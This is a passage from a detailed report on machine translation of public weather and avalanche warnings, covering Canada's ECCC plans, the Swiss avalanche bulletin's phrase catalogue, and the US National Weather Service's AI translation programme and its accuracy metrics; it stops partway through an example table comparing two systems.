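The translators corrected all these errors. The department chose the samples to show suppliers how the process worked, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Some drafts were much better; a snowfall warning needed mostly stylistic changes, and two of its sentences were left unchanged. The worst drafts contained a hurricane's name, an unusual comparison or a loosely written explanation. Routine snowfall warnings were much closer to text the software had already processed.

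### Plans to remove the translators

Environment Canada wanted translation in near real time without paying for a team on permanent standby. In its 2024 request, it expressed interest in full automation but also asked suppliers how their software would identify suspicious texts for checking. Flagging these texts would restore something like Météo's refusals, but only if the software could detect its own likely mistakes. That is harder for a system that can produce French for any input than for one that stops at an unknown word.

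The department, now called Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC), went further in a second request, which closed on 29 May 2026. ECCC's *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon* defines automated translation as a process completed without human intervention. People would still help develop and maintain the tool but would not handle individual translations. If the software flagged its translation of a hail warning as doubtful overnight, the department would need either a translator to read it or a rule for what to publish without one.

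The request did not invite bids or commit the department to buying anything. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reported in January 2026 that translators were still reviewing and editing the machine drafts and remained on call around the clock. The weather service had not disclosed how many translators it employed or how much replacing them would save.

### Generating both languages at once

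In August 2026, the department adopted another method for its fastest-moving hazards, severe thunderstorms and tornadoes. Forecasters now draw the warning area on a map. Semi-automated software generates the storm information in English and French simultaneously and sends it directly to users, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *New targeted warnings for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes* (2026). Forecasters previously had to type these details during the storm, a department spokesperson said in Cottage Life's *What is Environment Canada’s new “polygon” severe weather alert system?*.

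Generating both versions together removes the step that changed Rainy River to Saguenay. However, if the forecaster enters the wrong location, both versions will contain the mistake, and a badly worded French phrase in the software could appear in every warning that uses it. Translators can check the stored phrases before storm season. The Swiss avalanche bulletin goes further by using a phrase catalogue instead of free text.

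The idea is much older than the new warnings. *Bilingual Generation of Weather Forecasts in an Operations Environment* (Bourbeau, Carcagno and colleagues, 1990) describes a Canadian system built in 1988 and 1989 to produce daily marine forecasts for three regional centres. An experimental version generated English from forecast data in 1986, and its developers added French in 1987. According to Langlais and colleagues, one reason the method did not spread faster was that meteorologists preferred writing their own reports to choosing from templates.

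Edouard (2026), a manager at the department, told users of its weather data that the new method applied only to tornado and severe thunderstorm alerts. Free text in other warnings, such as those for freezing rain, still needs translating.

Better software also doesn't help when an alert is never translated. The rule on publishing in both languages applies to federal institutions, but provinces and local authorities also issue emergency alerts. In *Langues officielles et sécurité publique* (2025), a submission to the federal broadcasting regulator, Alberta's French-speaking association, ACFA, complains that public alerts too often go out only in English.

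## The Swiss avalanche bulletin and its phrase catalogue

Since November 2012, Switzerland's avalanche service has published its French, Italian and English warnings without anyone checking them first. Forecasters at the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) in Davos write each warning in German, using a catalogue of phrases that professionals translated in advance, and software assembles the other three versions. The catalogue largely prevents forecasters from writing the kind of unfamiliar sentences that Météo rejected afterwards.

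The bulletin rates the avalanche danger in each region from 1 (low) to 5 (very high) and gives a few sentences of detail, such as which slopes are dangerous and how large the avalanches could be. Its readers include off-piste skiers, mountain guides, local authorities and residents of mountain villages.

### Why the SLF built its own system

The morning bulletin is due at 8 am, and observers in the mountains send reports until just before then. For many years people translated the bulletin using a translation memory, and it was published in all four languages about an hour after the last change to the German text.

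Winkler, Kuhn and Volk (2014), in *Evaluating the fully automatic multi-language translation of the Swiss avalanche bulletin*, considered machine translation clearly too unreliable for life-critical warnings that nobody had time to proofread, although it would have been faster. Winkler worked at the SLF, so this is close to the institute's view. Their judgment concerned the software of the early 2010s, before neural translation came into general use.

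The SLF had 15 years of translated bulletins, but a comparison with the Canadian forecasts showed that they covered too few situations to train a statistical system. The developers could not copy a catalogue directly from them either, so a forecaster who spoke German and knew the other three languages well wrote new, simpler sentence patterns based on the old bulletins. The developers also checked that the catalogue could describe every level 5 situation from those 15 years.

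The catalogue covered only the description of the danger. The bulletin's section on snowpack and weather appears only in the evening and is less urgent, so forecasters continued to write it in their own words and translators continued to translate it.

### How the catalogue builds a sentence

The catalogue contains 110 sentence patterns, each with up to ten segments. The forecaster chooses a pattern and fills each segment from a pull-down menu. Some options contain smaller menus, such as one for slope steepness. *Fully automatic multi-language translation with a catalogue of phrases* (Winkler and Kuhn, 2015), an extended version of the evaluation, reports that the menus have between one and more than 250 options.

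Winkler and colleagues print a shortened pattern about how far or how large avalanches can become. A forecaster could fill it like this:

| Segment | German option | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *nasse Lawinen* | wet avalanches |
| 2 | *können* | can |
| 3 | *an sehr steilen Sonnenhängen* | on very steep sunny slopes |
| 4 | *oft* | in many cases |
| 5 | *weit vorstossen* | reach a long way |

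The German sentence follows the order of the table. In English, that order would give "Wet avalanches can on very steep sunny slopes in many cases reach a long way." The catalogue therefore moves segment 3 to the front: "On very steep sunny slopes wet avalanches can in many cases reach a long way." In French, the segment about slopes comes last. Each language has a fixed order for each pattern, whatever the forecaster chooses.

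That fixed order causes trouble when a menu mixes different kinds of words. Segment 3 offers *auch* ("also") as well as slopes, which would produce "Also wet avalanches can reach a long way." The translators therefore split the English segment in two, putting the slopes at the start of the sentence and "also" after "can". Reordering and splitting segments are the only changes the system permits in the target languages. Otherwise, the software only checks the spaces between segments and the capital letter at the start.

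A small number of translated options can produce a large number of sentences. The shortened pattern has three options in segment 1, one in segment 2, four in segment 3, three in segment 4 and four in segment 5, counting a blank as an option where the forecaster may leave a segment empty:

*3 × 1 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 sentences*

The translators had to translate only 13 entries to produce these sentences. The full catalogue uses 757 different German words and can generate several trillion sentences. Many make no sense, but forecasters would not choose those. Every sentence that makes sense in German must also be correct in the other three languages.

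### Rules that keep the grammar correct

The software cannot adjust a word to fit its neighbours, so the catalogue's author had to arrange the German in a way that worked in all four languages. Articles usually stay in the same option as their noun because they change with its gender and number. Prepositions usually stay with the noun too, so a forecaster selects "in Ticino" or "on the Rigi" as a unit.

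An adjective can have its own segment only if, within each language, all the nouns it might describe share the same gender and number. In Italian, the term for a full-depth avalanche, *scivolamento da reptazione*, was masculine, while the terms for other avalanches were feminine, so the SLF replaced it with the feminine *valanga da reptazione*.

German also has four grammatical cases. "Fresh snow drifts require caution" and "Fresh snow drifts represent the main danger" start with the same words in English. In German, the first needs *frischen Triebschnee* and the second *frischer Triebschnee*, so the catalogue cannot use the same option for both sentences.

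Pronouns were the least reliable part of the catalogue. German *diese* ("these") can refer to avalanches or to snow drifts, but Italian needs the feminine *queste ultime* for avalanches and the masculine *questi ultimi* for drifts. The menu therefore lists *diese* twice and shows the forecaster which noun each one stands for. This worked well for new sentences, but Winkler and Kuhn report occasional mistakes when forecasters copied a sentence from an old bulletin. These mistakes are hard to catch by proofreading the German, which is the same either way.

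A controlled natural language is a deliberately restricted version of an ordinary language. Earlier examples date from about 1980 and made texts easier to translate, but people generally still corrected the translations. Winkler and Kuhn cite research that found the same benefit for a controlled language designed for crisis management. The catalogue is stricter because it limits whole sentences, not just vocabulary and style. Yourope, an association of European music festivals, sets a similar limit for weather announcements to crowds. Its guidance bans idioms and humour and rules out any translation that has not been approved in advance.

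### Checks before and after launch

The catalogue can produce several trillion sentences, too many to read, so the developers checked it in three ways. Translators read sentences that a program had generated at random from each pattern. The catalogue's author went through every option in all four languages. Avalanche experts also wrote and checked invented bulletins in their native languages. These checks covered every individual option but only a sample of the combinations, so a rare combination could still contain an undiscovered error.

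At least two forecasters proofread each German description before publication. The translations then go out without further checking, within a few minutes of the last change. In the first two winters, a technical fault in the catalogue kept only one of about 8,000 descriptions from the public for more than two hours.

### The blind evaluation

Winkler and colleagues tested whether readers could distinguish catalogue texts from older ones, which forecasters had written freely and people had translated. They took 60 old descriptions from the winters of 2007–08 to 2011–12 and 60 catalogue descriptions from 2012–13, choosing evening bulletins from every second day between December and March. Visitors to the SLF website in February and March 2014 each received ten old and ten new texts in random order, in the language they were using on the site.

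The 204 participants with usable answers guessed whether each text was manual or automatic. They also rated how correct, easy to understand, pleasant to read and clear it was, on a scale that the researchers converted to numbers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The table gives the average of the four ratings.

| Language | Participants | Origin recognised | Rating of catalogue texts | Change from old texts |
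|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76 | 59% | 4.32 | +0.09 |
| French | 55 | 55% | 4.32 | −0.07 |
| Italian | 55 | 52% | 4.21 | −0.11 |
| English | 18 | 52% | 3.72 | 0.00 |

Participants recognised a text's origin 55% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is equivalent to recognising the origin of two texts out of 20 and guessing for the other 18.

French readers gave the catalogue lower marks for correctness and readability, and Italian readers for correctness and clarity. These drops were small but statistically significant. German ratings rose, perhaps because the author had designed the sentences in German. The researchers treated every rating as a separate observation, although each participant gave 20 per question. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so these differences are probably less certain than the significance tests indicate.

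English scored lowest for both kinds of text. Winkler and colleagues suspect that British translators and a European glossary produced terms unfamiliar to North American readers. The English test had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a drop as small as the Italian one.

In a larger survey at the same time, 2,313 readers rated the wording of two parts of the current bulletin. In all four languages, they scored the catalogue's danger descriptions slightly higher than the human-translated section on snowpack and weather, though only the German difference was significant. This survey was not blind and compared texts on different subjects, so it is weaker evidence. Some readers found the catalogue's repeated wording boring.

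### What the forecasters reported

All seven Swiss avalanche forecasters completed a questionnaire in February 2014, after writing about 2,000 descriptions with the catalogue. Five said they could "almost always" write exactly what they wanted, and two said they could in most situations. Two occasionally noticed minor limitations, but none reported a major one. Their workload had not changed, because they spent time searching for sentences but no longer had to check translations.

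Forecasters could add free text if the catalogue lacked a sentence, but none did in the first two winters. This suggests that the catalogue covered the situations that arose. However, forecasters had to supply any added sentence in all four languages, possibly minutes before the deadline, so choosing the nearest available sentence would have been much easier. They complained that the right sentence could be hard to find under time pressure and that they depended on the catalogue's author to keep it up to date.

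### What the evaluation did not test

The participants rated language quality without seeing the German original, so they could notice a grammatical mistake but not a fluent sentence that named the wrong slope. A mistake like Canada's replacement of Rainy River with Saguenay could have received full marks. The evaluation therefore doesn't measure how often critical errors occur. The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from the catalogue's author, who checked the translations and found them more exact than the old ones, whose translators had lacked time to correct small inconsistencies. This finding is plausible, but the author was assessing their own work.

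No one tested whether readers made safer decisions, either. According to the SLF's *Avalanche Bulletin Interpretation Guide* (2025), most accidents involve slab avalanches triggered by the victims or members of their group. A useful test would ask skiers who had read different versions which slopes they would cross. The catalogue's English bulletin for 19 April 2013 began, "Outgoing longwave radiation during the night will be reduced." The German is just as technical, so the translation is accurate, but many skiers would learn nothing from it. The next sentence helped by explaining that the snow would hardly freeze. The survey would not have reliably exposed this problem, because participants had to assume that readers knew the key technical terms.

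The description of the five levels of the avalanche danger scale has barely changed since 1993, according to the SLF's *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts* (2026), which invites readers to take part in a survey about that description.

The catalogue also succeeds largely because its subject is narrow. The Swiss bulletin covers five typical avalanche problems, such as new snow and wet snow, in a fixed set of regions. Its vocabulary is less than a tenth the size of that in Canada's weather forecasts. To issue the Lower Ashby warning this way, a flood service would need patterns for bridges, arrival times and escape on foot, as well as lists of local roads.

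Winkler and Kuhn expected the method to be hard to adapt to languages from other families because it uses almost no grammar. Its results in French and Italian are therefore a poor guide to how well it would work in Vietnamese or Yup'ik.

### What Alpine services use now

The SLF still appears to use the catalogue. Its English bulletin for the Binntal region, valid until 24 November 2026, contains the sentence "Avalanches can be released, even by a single winter sport participant" (SLF, 2026), which also appeared in a catalogue bulletin in February 2013. The bulletin now gives the weather mostly as figures. According to the SLF's guide, the danger description is published in four languages at 5 pm and updated at 8 am when needed. The text on snowpack and weather appears first in German, and the translations follow by 6 pm. PowderGuide, a website for off-piste skiers, describes forecasters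 sending the finished evening text to a translation agency.

The SLF uses neural translation for less urgent material. The guide credits a translation agency and, for part of the text, the commercial machine translator DeepL.

Tyrol in Austria and South Tyrol and Trentino in Italy adopted the Swiss catalogue for a joint bulletin. They use it to describe both the snowpack and the danger, and their forecasters can compose sentences in German or Italian, according to the Euregio Avalanche Report's *Avalanche forecast in 3 languages*. The original Swiss version worked only from German. The three services acknowledge that the sentences can sound unusual or repetitive. They now publish in seven languages, including Spanish, Catalan and Aranese, a language of the Spanish Pyrenees, according to the Euregio Avalanche Report's *Handbook*. These three added languages are Romance languages, like French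 and Italian, so adding them does not show whether the method works for languages with very different grammars.

The Austrian state of Carinthia joined them for the 2025–26 season, according to the Euregio Avalanche Report's *NEWS in Avalanche Bulletins for 2025/26 season*. Carinthia's bulletin for 27 December 2025 warned that wind slabs could be released "even by a single winter sport participant", another phrase used in Switzerland (Lawinenwarndienst.ktn.gv, 2025).

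The English avalanche bulletins from Styria, the state next to Carinthia, contain mistakes that look more like machine translation than a phrase catalogue, although the service does not state how it produces them. For 1 January 2026, Avalanche Service Styria (2025) warned of "a prone-to-triggering westerly wind", a description that fits snow but not wind. The same bulletin referred to "the existing snow cover, snowpack", as if software had pasted in both entries from a termbase. The previous day's text from Avalanche Service Styria (2025) had "stormy north-westerly winds", which makes sense, but also a garbled sentence about snow that "fell on a crust can form on an old snowpack". These are probably not critical errors, since readers can still learn from the bulletin where the dangerous snow lies.

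France's national weather service, Météo-France, publishes its avalanche bulletins in French. SnowBrains' *AvalancheClarity* describes an independent app that uses AI to translate them into eight languages, so the forecasters do not control the wording of the translations.

Unlike the SLF, Avalanche Canada translates its forecasts into French with DeepL and publishes them without review by professional translators, according to its *Automatic Translations*. Its forecasters can write whatever the situation requires, including sentences that nobody has translated before. The organisation chose DeepL after internal tests in which DeepL produced the most natural French and best preserved technical meaning. Staff monitor the translations regularly, but Avalanche Canada warns that technical terms may occasionally be wrong.

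## The US National Weather Service's AI translation programme

Like Avalanche Canada, the US National Weather Service publishes machine translations of free text, but it first trained the software on its own forecasts and warnings. In its hurricane pilot, bilingual forecasters reviewed every translation before publication, but the service now issues urgent warnings as unedited machine translations.

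Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the fullest account of how the programme works, but they are describing their own project. They include the programme's leader, Monica Bozeman, and staff of LILT, which supplies its software. GAO provides the most useful outside evidence, having examined the programme's planning and funding.

### From volunteers to a contractor

The service's office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has worked in both Spanish and English since the mid-1960s. Elsewhere, translation depended on whether forecasters there spoke another language. In 2014 the service created volunteer translation teams, whose members translated on top of their forecasting duties and were often overwhelmed, according to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues. The service had no standard way of translating, so translations differed between offices, and translators often followed the English word for word even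 when this lost the meaning.

*How the NWS is Training Artificial Intelligence to Address Language Accessibility Gaps* (Bozeman, 2024) lists the events that pushed the service towards automation. In 2021, the San Juan office asked for help translating the National Hurricane Center's products. That September, the remnants of Hurricane Ida flooded New York City. According to a news report Bozeman quotes, nearly all of the 11 people who died in flooded basements were of Asian descent. She presents language only as a possible factor in the deaths. A congressional committee later told the service to plan translations of all its products and warnings into other widely spoken languages.

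The programme began in early 2021 with a trial of AutoML, a commercial translation system from Google. The trial showed that the Weather Service needed to collect and format its past translations before it could train a model, and that it had no good way to distribute translated text. The Weather Service decided it needed outside help, asked companies for information in December 2021 and chose LILT for a nine-month pilot in San Juan.

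With AutoML, forecasters corrected a finished translation, and staff then fed the corrections back into the model. LILT's software adapts while the forecaster works. If the forecaster changes a word, the software revises its suggestion for the rest of the sentence. A second person checks the text and marks each sentence as reviewed, which adds it to a translation memory for reuse. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues considered this process more effective than AutoML, but they did not publish error rates for the two systems.

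The pilot covered three hurricane center products: the public advisory on an active storm, the more technical forecast discussion, and the outlook for areas where storms may form. The model's initial training data were English and Spanish versions of these texts from the 2017 to 2020 hurricane seasons.

In October 2023 the service opened an experimental public website with translations in Spanish and Simplified Chinese. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the service, announced that Samoan and Vietnamese would come next (NOAA, 2023). French followed later. The first public translations covered the areas served by the offices in San Juan, Miami, New York City and Pago Pago in American Samoa.

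### Teaching the model weather language

LILT's basic model could translate ordinary text, but it often translated weather terms by their everyday meanings. Bozeman collected examples, most of them from before the model had enough training.

| English term | Translated into | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Watch (an alert level) | Spanish | Clock or wristwatch |
| Rain showers | Spanish | Bathroom showers |
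| Snow accumulations | Spanish | Snow accusations |
| Trough of low pressure | Spanish | Feeding trough |
| Tornado warning | Chinese | Torpedo warning |
| Small craft advisory | Chinese | Advisory about small pieces of art |
| Waterspout | Chinese | Tornado |

The waterspout error is the hardest of these to spot, because a weather service could plausibly issue a tornado warning. The mistranslation of "watch" could also matter, since the word means that a hazard is possible but not yet certain or under way. Bozeman reported in 2024 that this error still happened occasionally.

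The Spanish training began with the San Juan archive of about 44,000 sentences, after linguists had removed at least 9,000 faults from it. The cleaning mattered because a model trained on two translations of the same phrase may produce either. Bozeman describes the faults as training the model to do something the service did not want.

LILT then wrote about 200 synthetic sentences to fill gaps in the archive (Bozeman gives the exact number as 186 passages). The sentences followed common forecast wording but varied the details. One pattern could produce both "Today will be sunny" and "Tomorrow will be cloudy", each followed by a choice of temperatures. The patterns resemble those in the Swiss avalanche catalogue, but LILT's model only learns from them and can still produce sentences that don't follow them.

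Terminologists also built a termbase. They extracted specialist terms from the archive, counted how often each occurred, and compared them with dictionaries and with glossaries from the Canadian government, the World Meteorological Organization and the weather service. The termbase overrides the model's word choice, so it can require *vigilancia* for "watch" and rule out *reloj*, the Spanish word for a clock.

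For each language, the service starts with 60,000 to 80,000 words of its own material, as many as Canada's weather alerts contain every ten days to two weeks. This can be enough because the model has already been trained on the language and needs only the weather vocabulary, but a collection this small can't include many rare events. According to MeriTalk's account of the GAO report, officials said initial training takes about three months.

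The service continues to train the model after launch on what it calls a "balanced diet". In chosen months of the year, professional translators and bilingual meteorologists correct the model's translations of selected texts, and the service trains the model on the corrected sentences. The texts cover different seasons, regions and hazards, and include both routine weather and major events. Without this variety, a model launched in summer might be trained on many texts about thunderstorms and very few about ice. The corrections improve future translations, but they aren't a check on the warnings that the model publishes in the meantime.

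### Choosing a Spanish that everyone understands

The San Juan forecasters traditionally translated "thunderstorm" as *tronada*. When the programme expanded beyond Puerto Rico, LILT researched the word and the service polled bilingual employees from different Spanish-speaking backgrounds. Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognise *tronada* but understood *tormenta* ("storm") and *tormenta eléctrica* ("electrical storm"), so the service added those two terms to the termbase for nationwide use.

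*Tronada* was a correct translation, but a Mexican family in Texas might not have understood from it that a thunderstorm was coming. A model trained only on the archive would have reproduced the word, and a comparison with San Juan's own translations would have counted it as a match. The only way to discover the problem was to ask people from outside Puerto Rico.

*Tormenta* on its own is less precise than "thunderstorm", and Puerto Rican readers lose a familiar word. The website partly makes up for this with pop-up notes that explain terms and list regional alternatives. The poll covered weather service employees, who may understand terms that would puzzle someone who has never read a forecast. Polling the public would be a stronger test.

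### How much time the software saved

In San Juan, translating a public advisory used to take 45 minutes or more. It took 10 to 15 minutes in 2022 and 5 to 7 minutes in 2023. The tropical weather outlook took 10 to 30 minutes to translate by hand, compared with 2 to 5 minutes in 2022 and 2 to 3 minutes in 2023.

These ranges are approximate, and Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues do not report how many texts they timed, but the drop is too large for rough timing to explain. Much of it probably came from the growing translation memory. Successive advisories on the same storm repeat many sentences, and the software could insert the approved Spanish for these while the forecaster worked on the rest.

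By the end, forecasters were changing only about 1% of the words, according to Bozeman. That figure includes sentences copied from memory, so the share of words needing correction was presumably higher in newly translated sentences, which are also the most likely to describe something unusual.

The time savings may be smaller for texts that repeat less. They also come from an office that has translated these products for decades. A forecaster who speaks Vietnamese at home but has never translated a warning could need longer to correct a draft, and most offices have nobody who could correct one in Samoan.

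### Reviewed translation and instant translation

The programme's aims included helping bilingual forecasters work faster and providing translations for offices with no bilingual forecasters. These two aims led to two different procedures.

| | Forecaster-reviewed translation | Instant translation |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it before publication | A bilingual forecaster | Nobody |
| Products | Hurricane advisories, discussions and outlooks in the San Juan pilot | Automated forecasts, watches and warnings on the translation website |
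| Time | 5 to 7 minutes for an advisory in 2023, then up to an hour for review | About a minute |
| Main risk | The translation arrives late | A mistake reaches the public |

In the San Juan pilot, a forecaster translated the text using LILT's suggestions. The translation then returned to the weather service's system, where forecasters had an hour to review and edit it before it was published automatically. This delay makes the method too slow for tornado warnings, since Bozeman's slides treat even 15 minutes as too long to translate one.

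Instant translation removes both human steps. If the weather service's local office issued the Lower Ashby flood warning, the process in Bozeman's slides would work roughly like this:

1. The office publishes the English warning, which triggers a script.
2. The script extracts the text and removes the line breaks that the service inserts every 69 characters, so that the software receives whole sentences.
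3. LILT's software inserts any approved translations it has stored and generates the rest.
4. The script restores the line breaks and adds a legal disclaimer.
5. It posts the translation on the website and emails it to a list that includes emergency managers.

The translation memory gives the least protection against errors in the place names and times that make a warning useful. If forecasters use the same wording every time, it might already contain "Climb to higher ground now, on foot". But the software would almost certainly have to generate a new translation for "Water will reach Mill Road by 9:15 pm", because no earlier warning would have contained that exact sentence.

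The National Weather Service's public explanation, *NWS Product Translations*, matches this account. Offices issue products in English, AI models translate them automatically, and the public can read the translations in near real time. The explanation mentions professional translators and bilingual forecasters only as the people who trained the models.

After publication, readers can give each translation a thumbs up or thumbs down, and human reviewers correct those with negative ratings. In Lower Ashby, the correction would probably come after the flood. Readers are also unlikely to notice mistakes in fluent text, so the ratings are more useful for finding clumsy wording than critical errors.

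It is less clear how much human review the hurricane center's Spanish products now receive. Starting with the 2025 season, the center made AI-translated Spanish an official service for five products: the tropical weather outlook, public advisories, forecast discussions, short storm updates and key messages. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues do not specify whether a forecaster reads each translation before publication, and official status does not guarantee that anyone has checked it.

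### What the disclaimer tells readers

The script attaches a notice to each translation stating that the text was produced automatically and "may contain omissions and errors". The notice adds that the weather service "cannot guarantee the accuracy of the converted text" and ends: "If there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version." NOAA's lawyers approved the wording, and the service translates the notice into the reader's language.

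The service is right to disclose that software did the translation, and its mention of omissions is unusually specific. Readers who know that something might be missing may look at a map or call a relative. However, the advice about the English version is of little use to people who cannot read English. A bilingual neighbour, a radio presenter or an emergency manager could compare the two versions, but that takes time.

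The notice also relies on readers doubting the translation, and a fluent error such as "Cross the bridge" might not make them doubt it. The wording protects the agency's position if the two versions conflict, but it probably prevents few of the accidents that a conflict could cause.

Putting the same warning on every translation could also make people too cautious, because readers cannot tell a routine forecast made mostly of approved sentences from an evacuation message the software has just generated. The service could inform them better by marking translations that a person has reviewed.

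### Which places and languages it covers

Published counts of participating offices differ mainly because they refer to different dates. In June 2025 the programme covered 30 local forecast offices and the hurricane center, for a total of 31. In December 2025 GAO reported that it covered about a quarter of local offices and the hurricane center. In January 2026 MeriTalk reported 36 local offices and the hurricane center.

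At that point the translations were in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The figure of 12 languages sometimes given seems to come from a table in Bozeman's 2024 slides that compared local areas by how many of 12 census language groups they contained. New York City and Los Angeles each had 11. The table measured the need for translation, and the service did not offer 12 languages.

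A separate list contains ten priority languages for 2026: Arabic, Chinese, French, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese. The service looked for languages in which at least 200,000 speakers, and more than 35% of all speakers, had limited English proficiency. Samoan is not on the list, though the service already translates into it. A national threshold can miss a language that is very important in one place, as Samoan is in American Samoa.

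The programme also does not cover Alaska Native languages. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that these languages have too little written text to train a model, and that supporting them would require investment and partnerships with the communities. The programme is therefore unlikely to help the Yup'ik speakers who received unusable documents from FEMA in 2022 any time soon.

Even in a supported language, real-time translated text is available only for areas with a participating office, while the service's graphics are available nationwide, according to a conference poster by Trujillo-Falcón (2026). The translations are not on the service's main website or local forecast pages, so people have to know about a separate site and work through several menus, according to GAO findings reported by MeriTalk. The service hopes that a redesigned main website and a publicity campaign will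 help.

The service's old distribution systems are part of the problem because they use a basic character set that cannot carry Chinese text or some accented European letters. Phone and broadcast alerts also do not include the AI translations, so the people most likely to see them are those who look up the weather themselves.

Local intermediaries can extend the reach of the translations. Bozeman quotes a report from Detroit that staff at a radio station regularly read the translated forecasts. In January 2024 they used the service's web pages and emails to warn new arrivals from Latin America and southern California about an approaching cold spell, and to tell them where to find winter clothing. The office in Columbia, South Carolina, received its first question in Spanish on Facebook during a tornado that month. These are anecdotes collected by the programme's leader, but the Detroit case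 suggests that a bilingual presenter who reads a translation on air may catch mistakes in it.

### The interruption in April 2025

The service's contract with LILT expired in March 2025. MeriTalk reported that a new policy delayed the renewal by requiring the Commerce Department to review every NOAA contract over $100,000. On 4 April, PBS News reported that the service had paused severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages.

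The contract lapse stopped the translated forecasts and warnings on the service's website. It should not have stopped the Spanish phone alerts, which the service produces from templates without AI. About three weeks after the contract expired, the service signed a revised one. It announced on a Thursday that translations would resume by the end of the following Monday, according to Associated Press' *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*. Experts had told the news agency that people could miss potentially life-saving warnings while translations were stopped. The report did not identify anyone who had been harmed.

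Tests of translation quality do not measure interruptions in service. If warnings were spread evenly through the year, a three-week gap would have left about 6% of them untranslated, however accurate the software was the rest of the time. April is also an active month for tornadoes in much of the United States. The service could not easily return to manual translation, which it had replaced partly because it considered the work unsustainable.

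The revised contract cut annual spending from about $1 million to $600,000, according to Nextgov. The service had allocated about $2.7 million to the project over financial years 2022 to 2025. It kept the five existing languages but could not start developing models for others before April 2026. Officials told GAO that the revised contract limited their ability to update and improve the models.

That last restriction may matter more for reliability than the delay in adding languages. The balanced diet is meant to keep the models from becoming outdated. If the service corrects fewer translations, mistakes such as *reloj* for "watch" could persist for longer, and new terms would take longer to reach the termbase. The published accounts do not establish how much correction continued after the cut, so it is not known whether quality has declined.

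### What GAO found in January 2026

The US Government Accountability Office concluded that AI could play a key part in making weather information more accessible. It also found that the National Weather Service had not documented measurable performance goals, the resources it needed or the challenges facing the project, and had not updated its plan for the longer term.

Officials said they had not updated the plan because they did not yet know how the project would fit into wider work, such as the website redesign, and because Congress had not required an update. The first reason is understandable for an experiment, but less convincing five years after the programme began, when the hurricane center already treats its Spanish translations as an official service.

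Measurable goals would affect safety as well as management. The service could, for example, set a maximum number of critical errors per thousand warnings for each language, and a deadline for reaching it. Without such a target, it can show that translation has become faster and that more offices have joined, but it has no agreed standard for deciding whether Vietnamese flood warnings are good enough to publish without review. Officials and others GAO interviewed also wanted stronger oversight and human review of translations.

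Funding was another weakness. When the House committee asked for a translation plan for financial year 2023, it expected the service to request additional funding for 2024. The service did not request dedicated funds in 2024, 2025 or 2026, according to MeriTalk. For 2026, officials told GAO that they were waiting for guidance on Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language. In its budget document, the service nevertheless said it would continue translating key products into all five languages.

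GAO's one recommendation was for an updated plan with measurable goals and deadlines, a list of the money, staff and technology needed for each goal, and strategies for dealing with potential obstacles. NOAA agreed and promised to include it in a broader language access plan. GAO lists the recommendation as open and has not confirmed any action.

### Proposals in Congress in late 2026

The Senate unanimously passed a large weather bill on 10 November 2026 and sent it to the House, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Leads Unanimous Senate Passage of Weather Act Reauthorization* (2026). The bill addresses translation only indirectly. The version introduced in February, the U.S. Senate's *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would have NOAA consider AI "models specifically trained on weather terminology" when recommending ways to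 improve public warnings. The LILT models fit that description, but the provision does not require NOAA to translate anything.

The same version calls for research into whether people in hurricane-prone areas can get forecasts and warnings in their first language, and into how language barriers affect access to them. This research could produce the evidence about ordinary readers that the programme lacks. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill's main provisions, *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), concentrates on forecasting, radar and weather radio and does not mention translation.

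The bill itself would not pay for the programme either. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the bill would cost about $2.9 billion from 2027 to 2031, if Congress separately provides the money (Skinner, 2026, *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal*). House approval is likely but not assured. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate (Gerard, 2026, *Senate unanimously passes the Weather Act reauthorization bill*).

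Later in the same week, the Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft budget for 2027. The accompanying statement encourages the weather service to continue its AI translation and make it a formal operational programme, according to Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*. The statement does not order the service to do this, and the budget was still a draft. If the service does so, it will have to decide which translations a person must read before publication and who will read them when the contract next runs out.

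## How the National Weather Service scores its translations

GAO found no measurable goals for the weather service's translation programme, but the people who run it quote accuracy figures. In June 2026 Trujillo-Falcón told his university's news bureau that the software translates some products "with accuracy scores above 95%" (Yoksoulian, 2026, *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*). NC State University's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025), a profile of Bozeman, put accuracy for Spanish at about 99%.

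A reader could easily take this to mean that at least 95% of warnings are correct. The figures almost certainly come from Word Prediction Accuracy (WPA), which measures how often a human translator accepts the next word the software suggests. LILT, the supplier, does not calculate WPA for translations published without an editor, and these include the most urgent warnings.

### What Word Prediction Accuracy measures

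LILT built its software for translators who see suggestions as they type. Stiefel and Manning (2024), in *Fine-tuning AI Language Translation Models for NWS Applications*, define the measure as the share of predicted words that the translator accepts:

*WPA = predicted words that the translator accepts ÷ all words that the software predicts*

Wuebker, Green and colleagues, most of whom worked at LILT, define WPA more exactly in *Models and Inference for Prefix-Constrained Machine Translation* (2016). The software receives the source sentence and the words the translator has written so far, and predicts the next word. A prediction scores 1 if it matches the translator's next word and 0 if it doesn't. WPA is the average score over many predictions. LILT's current product may calculate it slightly differently.

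Suppose a forecaster is translating "Do not cross the bridge" as *No cruce el puente*. The table shows the suggestions of two imaginary systems.

| Words written so far | Forecaster's next word | System A suggests | System B suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | *No* | *No* | *Cruce* |
| *No* | *cruce* | *atraviese* | *cruce* |
| *No cruce* | *el* | *el* | *el* |
| *No cruce el* | *puente* | *puente* | *puente* |
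| WPA | | 75% | 75% |

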